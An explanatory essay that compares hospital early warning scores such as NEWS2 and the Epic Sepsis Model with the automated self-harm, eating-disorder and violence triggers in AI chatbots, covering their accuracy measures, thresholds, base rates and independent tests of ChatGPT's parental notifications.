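# Lessons from clinical early warning scores for automated user-risk triggers in AI products

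## What hospital early warning scores and AI user-risk triggers are

An early warning score is a number that hospital staff or software compute from several routine measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, to estimate the risk that a patient will soon get worse. When the number reaches a set level, the hospital's rules require staff to measure again sooner, fetch a doctor or send an emergency team. A user-risk trigger is an automated rule or model in an AI product that starts an action when a user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI has several in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and depending on the case, it may message a parent or a friend the user chose in advance, or report the user to the police.

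Hospitals have used early warning scores since the 1990s, and researchers have studied them at length. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) drew on 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. Most of the AI triggers date from 2025 and 2026 and have not been studied on that scale. But the two kinds of system are built alike, so hospitals' experience with the scores is a natural place to look for what the triggers can do and where they tend to fail.

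### Why hospitals began to score patients

Many patients who have a cardiac arrest (the heart stops pumping blood) on an ordinary ward show abnormal breathing, pulse or blood pressure for hours beforehand. Often a nurse had recorded the readings but nobody had acted on them. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) gives the reasoning that led to early warning scores: worsening measurements come before bad outcomes, staff may fail to recognise them, and the delay in treatment then makes the outcome worse. Wards already had the measurements but needed a rule for when a set of readings was bad enough to call someone.

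A hospital early warning score gives points to each of six measurements, usually heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate, blood oxygen level and level of consciousness. The further a reading is from normal, the more points it gets, and the total represents the patient's overall state. The total also gives a junior nurse something more concrete than an impression to report to a doctor at night.

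Morgan and colleagues published the first UK early warning score in 1997. Hospitals then devised their own versions, so staff who changed hospitals could encounter a different scale. The Royal College of Physicians issued a common score, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. Bonnici and colleagues note that by 2016 British hospitals had to have a policy, based on an early warning score, for escalation (passing a case to someone with more authority or means to act), but the hospitals did not all use the same score. The four Oxford hospitals in that study had a local one, and Pospíšil and colleagues counted more than 39 scoring tools across the reviews they read.

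Electronic records then moved the arithmetic from nurses to software. On paper, staff sometimes gave a reading the wrong points or added the points incorrectly. In the Oxford system, called SEND, a nurse enters the readings on a tablet beside the patient, and the software computes the score and displays the hospital's advice for it. Automated sepsis alerts run without anyone on the ward deciding to calculate a score. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. The alert programs scan vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record and notify staff when the pattern suggests sepsis. Of all the hospital tools, these are the most similar to software that scans conversations.

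### The chain from signal to outcome

Pospíšil and colleagues distinguish the early warning score, which is only a number, from the early warning system, which combines the number with rules about who must do what. Dividing the system further into eight steps makes it easier to see where it fails.

On an Oxford ward, software turns the readings (*signal*) into a *score*. If the score reaches the *threshold* of 3, the system automatically marks the patient as at risk (*flag*). A nurse then considers whether the flag makes sense for this patient (*review*) and calls a doctor (*alert*). The doctor examines and treats the patient (*response*), who recovers or does not (*outcome*). A score may have more than one threshold. Under NEWS, a total of 5 typically leads to closer monitoring and a total of 7 to an urgent clinical review or an emergency response.

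Even an accurate score doesn't help a patient if a later step fails. Oxford's rules required staff to take a new set of readings within an hour for any patient scoring 3 or above. Local audits suggested that staff did not consistently do this, and Bonnici and colleagues planned their study using an earlier one in which only about half of such patients had another set within three hours. They call the doctors, facilities and procedures used to respond to a score its "effector arm". Because the SEND software did nothing to strengthen that arm, they chose the time to the next set of readings as their main measure of its effect, rather than deaths.

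### The triggers AI companies use

OpenAI launched parental notifications on 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager first link their ChatGPT accounts. If software then detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI's launch announcement, *隆重介紹家長控制* (2025), says that some alarms will be false but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

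OpenAI has extended these notifications twice. Since 13 July 2026, it has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, which it does not intend to include fiction, gaming, talk about the news or general anger. On 18 August 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced notifications related to eating disorders. Parents receive a brief description of the type of concern, never a transcript. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check every self-harm and eating-disorder case before a message goes out, but the review of account bans "may differ". Either the parent or the teenager can stop the notifications at any time by unlinking the accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

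Adults have had an optional equivalent, Trusted Contact, since May 2026. A user names one other adult, who must accept the role within a week. When software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then check the case, and if they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under one hour for the review, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the material.

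OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for possible violence against other people. Software, including classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and lists of blocked terms, flags a conversation or an account. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the level of risk against structured criteria. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The company keeps these criteria flexible because a person planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing to a chatbot. Many users had not known that any of this could happen. Al-Sibai reported in the magazine Futurism an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed, deep in a long blog post, that it might refer threats to the police.

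On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a trigger that will let ChatGPT close a conversation automatically. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this can happen if the user seems preoccupied with violence or with badly hurting somebody, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account after several such closures. The company promised to begin the rollout within weeks. It has not defined the warning signs, as *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell how low the threshold is.

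Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, handles self-harm differently. A separate classifier scans conversations, and when it flags one, the user sees a banner with helplines for their region. Anthropic's self-harm protocol does not mention messaging a relative or friend. The user can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and the company sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines. The classifier is designed to flag fiction centred on suicide as well. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* defends the low threshold in nearly the same words OpenAI used about alerting parents, saying the company would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone. The argument is stronger for a banner, because the user can dismiss a mistaken one with a click, whereas a mistaken message to a parent may give them false information about the user's state of mind.

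Anthropic may also report threats against others to the police. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), it did so in October 2026 after a Florida woman allegedly threatened in a chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. Human reviewers made the report, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Character.AI, whose users talk with chatbots that play characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025, half a year before OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes the two companies' controls as similar.

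Not all of these triggers include human review. A flag leads directly to Claude's banner or the automatic ending of a chat. For self-harm notifications and referrals to police, a person reviews the flag before the company contacts anyone outside it.

### How to describe accuracy

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. The table shows this for 1,000 imaginary patients, assuming that 100 of them will die in hospital. Its other numbers are calculated from results for SOFA, a score of organ failure. Pospíšil and colleagues report that, in studies of patients with sepsis, SOFA flagged 89% of those who later died in hospital and left 69% of the others unflagged.

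| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 89 | 279 |
| **Not flagged** | 11 | 621 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 89 of the 100 patients who died, or 89%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 621 of the 900 survivors, or 69%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are true cases, here 89 of 368, or 24%, so about three in four flags concern a patient who survives. Nurses and reviewers notice positive predictive value most, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of the scored population that has the condition or will have the event.

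Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, because a lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more people who are in no danger. qSOFA, a shorter relative of SOFA, has the opposite balance, with a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 88%. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since those for qSOFA concern deaths within 28 or 30 days. But a hospital that chose between the tools on "accuracy" alone would not know whether to expect more missed cases or more false alarms.

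*Discrimination* measures how well a score ranks cases above non-cases, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, which runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Pospíšil and colleagues report that in emergency departments NEWS reaches an AUROC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours and 0.77 for death at any time during the hospital stay. Danger in the next day is easier to predict than danger further off, which matters for a company trying to predict an attack that may be months away.

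*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred patients a 20% risk, about twenty of them will have the predicted event. A model can rank people perfectly and still have poor calibration. Halving every predicted risk, for example, keeps the order the same, but a rule such as "call a doctor above 20%" would then miss many of the patients it should catch.

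The companies' descriptions of their triggers don't include figures of this kind. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic published test results for its late-2025 models. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That percentage measures the chatbot's replies, not how many people at risk the separate classifier misses or how many of its flags are false. OpenAI's announcements of parental notifications and Trusted Contact don't include those rates either.

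### How a user differs from a patient

Nurses take the same readings from a patient on a schedule, whether or not the patient feels like talking, and a missed round leaves a visible gap in the chart. An AI company sees only what the user types. The text may be a confession, a joke, fiction or a question on behalf of a friend, and a person in serious danger may type nothing at all. A user who stops writing may be in trouble or may have stopped for an ordinary reason. OpenAI tries to compensate for this by looking for patterns within long conversations and across several of them, since a message that seems harmless alone can look different beside others. The added context is still limited to what the user chose to write.

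A ward also has a treating team. A nurse who sees a high score can repeat the readings within minutes, and a doctor can examine the patient and start treatment. A chatbot company's reviewers cannot visit the user, and the people it alerts are mostly parents and friends with no clinical training, or police officers who know nothing about the person beyond the report. OpenAI advises parents who get a notification to check in, ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment and help the teenager reach a professional or a helpline. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the response, which all the earlier steps depend on, to someone the company does not employ or train and may be unable to reach.

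The last difference is that hospitals can learn more about outcomes than AI companies can. In the Oxford study, Bonnici and colleagues planned to take deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive-care admissions from databases the hospitals already kept, for patients both above and below the threshold. With those records, a hospital can fill in all four cells of the table. A company rarely finds out what happened to a user after an alert, and it hears still less about the people it never flagged, unless a death or an attack reaches the news or a court. It can count its flags and have reviewers judge whether they looked justified, but it cannot work out its trigger's sensitivity among real users because it cannot count the cases it missed.

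Simulated users can fill part of that gap, because the tester knows which of them are supposed to be in crisis. In November 2026 a nonprofit published *Safety Not Found*, a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as children. In almost all the cases where a child appeared to be in crisis, no parent received a notification, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). If the result holds up, the chain as a whole had very low sensitivity in that test. The result doesn't show which part of the chain failed, and each possible failure would need a different fix. The software may have missed the signs, or it may have flagged them and reviewers dismissed the cases or had not yet reached them.

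## How separate signals are combined into one score

Because temperature and pulse are measured in different units, NEWS2, the current version of Britain's national early warning score, converts each reading into points that can be added together. The table of points is published, so anyone can check a score by hand. Newer hospital models use past records to set how much each reading counts. OpenAI has named the kinds of tool it uses to find users at risk, but has not said how it combines their results.

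### The arithmetic of NEWS2

NEWS2 gives each measurement between 0 and 3 points. It adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, since a normal oxygen level is less reassuring in someone who needs a mask to reach it. The table shows the bands from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), with one patient's scores in the last column.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient |
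|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22: **2** |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 94%: **1** |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | No: **0** |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 105: **1** |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 112: **2** |
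| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or less than fully awake | Alert: **0** |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4: **1** |
| **Total** | | | | | **7** |

A nurse who considered these readings one at a time would find none of them alarming and might reasonably leave the patient until the next round. Together they score 7. At that level, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) recommends an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and usually a move to a ward with closer monitoring. At 5 or 6, a doctor or specialist nurse should review the patient urgently. From 1 to 4, a ward nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more.

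A small change in a measurement can change the score if it crosses the boundary between two bands. If this patient's pulse were 110 instead of 112, the total would be 6 and the emergency team would not be called, although a difference of two beats a minute means very little medically. Hospitals accept this because the bands keep the sum simple enough to do at a bedside.

The college's working group set the points in NEWS by reviewing and debating the ranges that existing scores used and by analysing a hospital's records. Some of its members then tested the score on 198,755 sets of readings from 35,585 hospital stays. NEWS ranked patients by their risk of death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours better than 33 other scores did. These members were testing their own group's score, but researchers elsewhere have since reported good results too.

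Later refinements have not always helped. Some patients with chronic lung disease should have an oxygen saturation of only 88–92%, because too much oxygen can harm them. In 2017 the college released NEWS2, which gave these patients a separate oxygen scale on which 97% with extra oxygen scores 3 instead of 0. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* examined 48,898 patients whose diagnoses put them at risk of this harm. NEWS2 ranked their risk of death within 24 hours less accurately than the older version did (AUROC 0.860 versus 0.881). The new scale may still prevent staff from giving too much oxygen, but AUROC does not measure that.

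### Why one extreme reading calls for review

Another patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings would score only 3, the same as someone with three slightly abnormal readings. Based on the total alone, the next set of readings could wait four to six hours. But a pulse of 135 may be dangerous even if the patient's temperature is normal, and the total doesn't show whether the points came from one reading or several.

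NEWS2 therefore also calls for a response when any one measurement scores 3, whatever the total. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires readings at least every hour and a review by the medical team in these cases. New confusion scores 3, so a patient who suddenly cannot say where they are gets a review even if their vital signs are normal. Staff may also call for help at any score if they are worried.

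The 2012 version of NEWS treated a score of 3 on any single measurement like a total score of 5. Researchers later analysed a large set of patient records to test this rule. According to the Royal College of Physicians, escalating care for every single 3 would increase workload by 40% compared with acting only on totals of 5 or more, but would increase the detection of bad outcomes by only 3%. The 2017 revision kept the urgent review for a single 3 but lowered its risk level. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes a single 3 as "low–medium" risk and a total of 5 as medium.

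Whether sums beat single signs in general is less settled. The college cites systematic reviews that favour sums. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, an emergency department study of 1,586 patients, found that neither approach predicted well at the cut-offs tested and that the single-sign system had the strongest association with death. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* reports that single signs outperformed NEWS, partly because of a lower threshold for calling the team. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, since a lower threshold would also make a sum more sensitive.

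### Scores that software learns from past patients

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records. Its first version was a logistic regression, which is still a weighted sum:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an item from the patient's record, such as a pulse or a laboratory result, and each b is the weight the software learned for that item from past patients. The second line converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which Epic displays on a scale from 0 to 100. Training also penalised large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns. Epic developed the model on records from three healthcare organisations, and the model produced a new score every 20 minutes.

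In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. A tree can weight a reading differently depending on the others, so a fast pulse may count for more in a patient whose blood pressure is falling. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model with 66 inputs that updates every 15 minutes. Its 0–100 score ranks patients, but a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% risk. Each health system picks its own threshold. The trees give hospitals flexibility, but a nurse can no longer work out why a patient scored 30 by adding up points.

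Epic's Deterioration Index uses similar data to predict decline from any cause. CONCERN, which researchers have since tested in a trial, is more unusual because it uses nurses' charting patterns, such as how often and when they record readings and add notes. A worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often than the schedule requires, and those extra visits appear in the record before the vital signs become clearly abnormal.

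### When an input reflects a clinician's suspicion

CONCERN uses the suspicions of staff on purpose, and a nurse's worry may be new information to a doctor who has not seen the patient since morning. A sepsis model can pick up a doctor's own suspicions by accident. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, or a lactate test, which can show that organs are not getting enough oxygen. The doctor may also start antibiotics. If the model uses these orders as inputs, its score rises and the doctor gets an alert about something they already suspected.

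*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the first Epic model's accuracy depended on this, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
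|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of a treatment plan | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks good in the first row, but that row includes scores from after the patient had sepsis. The second row is the usual test, and an earlier validation at the same hospital had already found the model weak on it. Even that test overstates the model's performance, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues excluded all scores after the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

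The "treatment plan" in the last row includes tests as well as treatment. The AUROC was 0.55 when the cut-off was the first antibiotics or fluids, and 0.49 when it was the first blood culture or lactate test. The model was slightly useful between suspicion and treatment, but almost no use before suspicion.

The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because less information of every kind is available early in a stay. To separate this from the effect of clinicians' suspicions leaking into the model through their orders, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger fall suggests that orders had been inflating its results. The study covers only one medical centre.

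*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version of the sepsis model still uses data on medication and procedures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems. These are high, but a hospital would also need to know how many correct predictions came before a doctor had acted.

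The developers' choice of target can add to the problem. Epic trained the second version to predict when patients meet Sepsis-3, a formal definition of the condition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met the definition. A model could therefore predict its target an hour or two ahead and still alert a doctor hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

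A user-risk trigger could have the same weakness if its classifier reads the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. Once the chatbot has recognised a crisis and given a helpline number, that reply makes the conversation easy to flag, just as a blood culture does for a patient. A company that tested the classifier on whole conversations would therefore overestimate how well it works. For a stricter test, the company could remove everything from the chatbot's first crisis response onwards and count how many cases the classifier still found.

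### What OpenAI discloses about its signals

OpenAI lists four kinds of tool that analyse what users write and do. *Classifiers* usually give a piece of text a score for each category, such as self-harm or violence. *Reasoning models* are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering, so a company can give one a written policy and ask whether a conversation breaks it. *Hash matching* turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known prohibited files. *Blocklists* contain terms or other items that the software should catch wherever they appear. OpenAI also searches for patterns across conversations, and reviewers may consider a user's behaviour over time.

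A hash match works like NEWS2's single-value rule, because one match can be enough to start a review. A classifier's score is more like points, which a company could add up over several messages. OpenAI has not said which of its tools can start a review alone and which only contribute to a total, and it has not published the weights, thresholds or error rates.

There is a fair argument for keeping some of this secret. A patient has little reason to fake a normal pulse, but someone planning an attack could use a published threshold to stay just below it. The argument is much weaker for error rates. Knowing that a trigger misses, say, 30% of cases does not show anyone how to evade it, but could help a parent decide how far to rely on it. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked for figures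 on how often the system fails to send an alert it should send, how long alerts take to reach parents, and how many families have linked their accounts. Both work with Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families.

### Age prediction decides which rules apply

These signals can lead to a message to a parent only if ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager. Hospitals also have to check whether a scoring system applies to a patient, but they normally know the patient's age. NEWS2 is not for children under 16 or pregnant women, and a clinician must decide which patients belong on its special oxygen scale and record the decision in their notes.

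Often the only age OpenAI has for a user is the one they typed at sign-up. In January 2026, it said it would use a machine-learning model to find under-18s among users who say they are adults. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, lists the model's inputs as the age of the account, the times of day it is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. An adult misclassified as a teenager can leave the teen version by verifying their age with an outside service, but a teenager misclassified as an adult stays in the adult version.

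The institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats on puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it deliberately requires several signals and may take up to two weeks to make a prediction. Until then, it said, users get some extra content protections, weaker than those in the teen version. The one-week test showed that a child can spend a week in the adult version after repeatedly stating their age, though the accounts might have switched after the test ended. OpenAI has a reason not to act on one sentence, since adults joke, write fiction and paste in other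 people's words. But a user who says "I'm 13" many times in a week of conversations about middle school has given more than one signal.

A parent is alerted only if every step succeeds, so the chances of success multiply. In an invented example, OpenAI recognises 90% of teenage users, 30% of those have linked a parent's account, and the trigger catches 80% of crises among linked teenagers. If these chances are independent, a parent hears about 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or roughly 22%, of the crises. Improving the trigger from 80% to 100% would raise this only to 27%. The example shows why Torney and Radesky asked about linked accounts as well as missed alerts.

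### The October 2026 test of parental notifications

The age test was part of a larger assessment that the institute published on 7 October 2026. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half from 13 July to 17 August, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the rest from 25 August to 28 September. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

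To find out what triggers an alert to a parent, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They then played four teenagers: a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who wants to cut herself more deeply, a 17-year-old who restricts her eating despite fainting, and a 16-year-old who has been making herself vomit for a year. They held separate conversations of under 5, 15, 30 and 45 minutes as each character, and also hour-long conversations as two of them. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

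The institute did receive alerts during its wider testing of crisis conversations. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from a linked 13-year-old's account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The institute received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another 13-year-old's account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. The institute again received two alerts, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the test on that subject. Neither of these alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as the sensitive conversations continued.

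Two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean a sensitivity of under 1%, because OpenAI does not promise one alert per message, and a parent who received 251 alerts would soon stop reading them. Many of the prompts also concerned conditions, such as psychosis, for which OpenAI has not announced parental notifications. On this account, the parent received one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more serious.

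The assessment also covered ChatGPT's own replies to teenagers in crisis. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that gave one fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, and the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed hotline information for under-18s increasing over the same period.

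OpenAI's main objection, which it raised with the institute while reviewing a draft, is that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. A spokesperson told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that the delay allows time for identity checks, so that the company doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. In an Associated Press story on ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), OpenAI said that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate".

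The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that failures occurred "well beyond that window". This answers part of the objection. The recently linked accounts can't show how well OpenAI detects a crisis, though they do reveal a gap of several hours that its help pages did not mention until after the test. Only the accounts linked for longer provide evidence about detection, and the institute does not say how many there were.

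Funding is another possible source of bias, although its direction is unclear. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from makers of products it evaluates and claims full editorial independence. ABC News reports that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media. That might have encouraged a gentler verdict, which the institute clearly did not give, but other technology companies also fund the group.

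### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than the seriousness of a single disclosure. If so, OpenAI's trigger would resemble a NEWS2 total without the single-value rule. A teenager who described a plan to die one evening, after months of using ChatGPT for homework, might not trigger an alert, just as the total alone might not flag the patient with a pulse of 135 and five normal readings.

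The institute's dates make this explanation less certain. The self-harm alert after the launch came on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, and one of the earlier alerts came three hours after the first crisis-level message. Both intervals are much shorter than weeks, so they fit the explanation only if the accounts had already built up a relevant history. The eating-disorder alert came on 11 September, but OpenAI had switched on that type of notification only the day before, so its timing may be unrelated to the account's history. For the same reason, conversations about eating disorders on the new accounts before 10 September could not have led to an alert.

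The accounts that produced no alerts were free, while the account that produced the alerts after the launch was paid. The paid account had also received hundreds of prompts, which gave the software many more chances to flag something. Either of these factors, or the time since linking, could explain some of the difference in alerts.

If a user's history counts, it could add points to the score, so that a worrying message counts for more after several others. That would be sensible, because a single message is often more ambiguous than a pattern. Hospitals have little evidence on this. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* notes that nearly all studies of early warning scores used a single set of readings. History could instead be a requirement for any alert, so that even the most explicit message on a new account would not trigger one. A hospital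 that worked this way would ignore a patient's first dangerous reading because the earlier ones had been normal.

NEWS2 takes a middle course, in which a single extreme reading prompts an urgent review and the emergency team is kept for high totals. A company could likewise send every explicit statement of suicidal intent to a reviewer, whatever the account's history, and let the reviewer decide whether to contact a parent. This might add considerable work, judging by the 40% figure for NEWS, and reviewers would also have to recognize jokes and fiction, a problem that doesn't arise with a pulse reading. Still, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a first explicit disclosure. This shows that such a rule is possible, but those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI could afford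 the reviewers.

OpenAI may already have a rule like this. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had people use a child's account while they monitored the linked parent's inbox, as in the *Safety Not Found* test. When no alert arrives, neither test shows which part of the chain failed. Testers who play only teenagers in crisis also can't learn how many false alerts reach the parents of teenagers who are fine.

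Outsiders could test the role of account history by running the same script on new accounts, accounts with months of homework conversations, and accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. All the accounts would have the same subscription and have been linked at least a day earlier. If only the last group produced alerts, history would be the likely reason. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's internal record of flags and decisions to find out whether the software failed to flag the other cases or the reviewers decided against an alert.

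## Thresholds, base rates and false alarms

A lower threshold would make OpenAI's trigger miss fewer teenagers in crisis, but more parents would get a message about a child who is fine. The number of extra false alarms depends on the trigger's specificity and on how rare crises are.

### Deriving the predictive value

Suppose a system scores N people. Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. There are N × b true cases, and the system flags N × b × s of them. There are N × (1 − b) non-cases, and the system wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × (1 − c) of those. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

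PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

The organ-failure score SOFA had a predictive value of 24% when 100 of 1,000 patients died. If only 10 of the 1,000 died, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of about 3%. There would be a tenth as many true flags but almost the same number of false ones, because the number of survivors would rise only from 900 to 990.

The odds that a flagged person is a true case equal the odds before the flag multiplied by s / (1 − c), the positive likelihood ratio. If this ratio is 10, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%, but if the odds start at 1:9,999, it raises them to 10:9,999, a probability of only 0.1%.

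### The Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan

By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, with little independent evidence of how well it worked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a threshold score of 6. The table is calculated from their published counts.

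| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The base rate was 7%, the sensitivity 33%, the specificity 83% and the AUROC 0.63. With the unrounded figures, the formula gives a predictive value of 12%, which matches the direct count of 843 sepsis cases among 6,971 stays with an alert. The model issued alerts in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its likelihood ratio was only about 1.9, so an alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from 7% to 12%.

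At a positive predictive value of 12%, staff would evaluate about eight patients to find one who had sepsis at some point in the stay. If they re-evaluated patients every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would evaluate 109 for each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Few patients develop sepsis in any given four hours, so the base rate is much lower than for a whole stay.

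Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before it turns on the model. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

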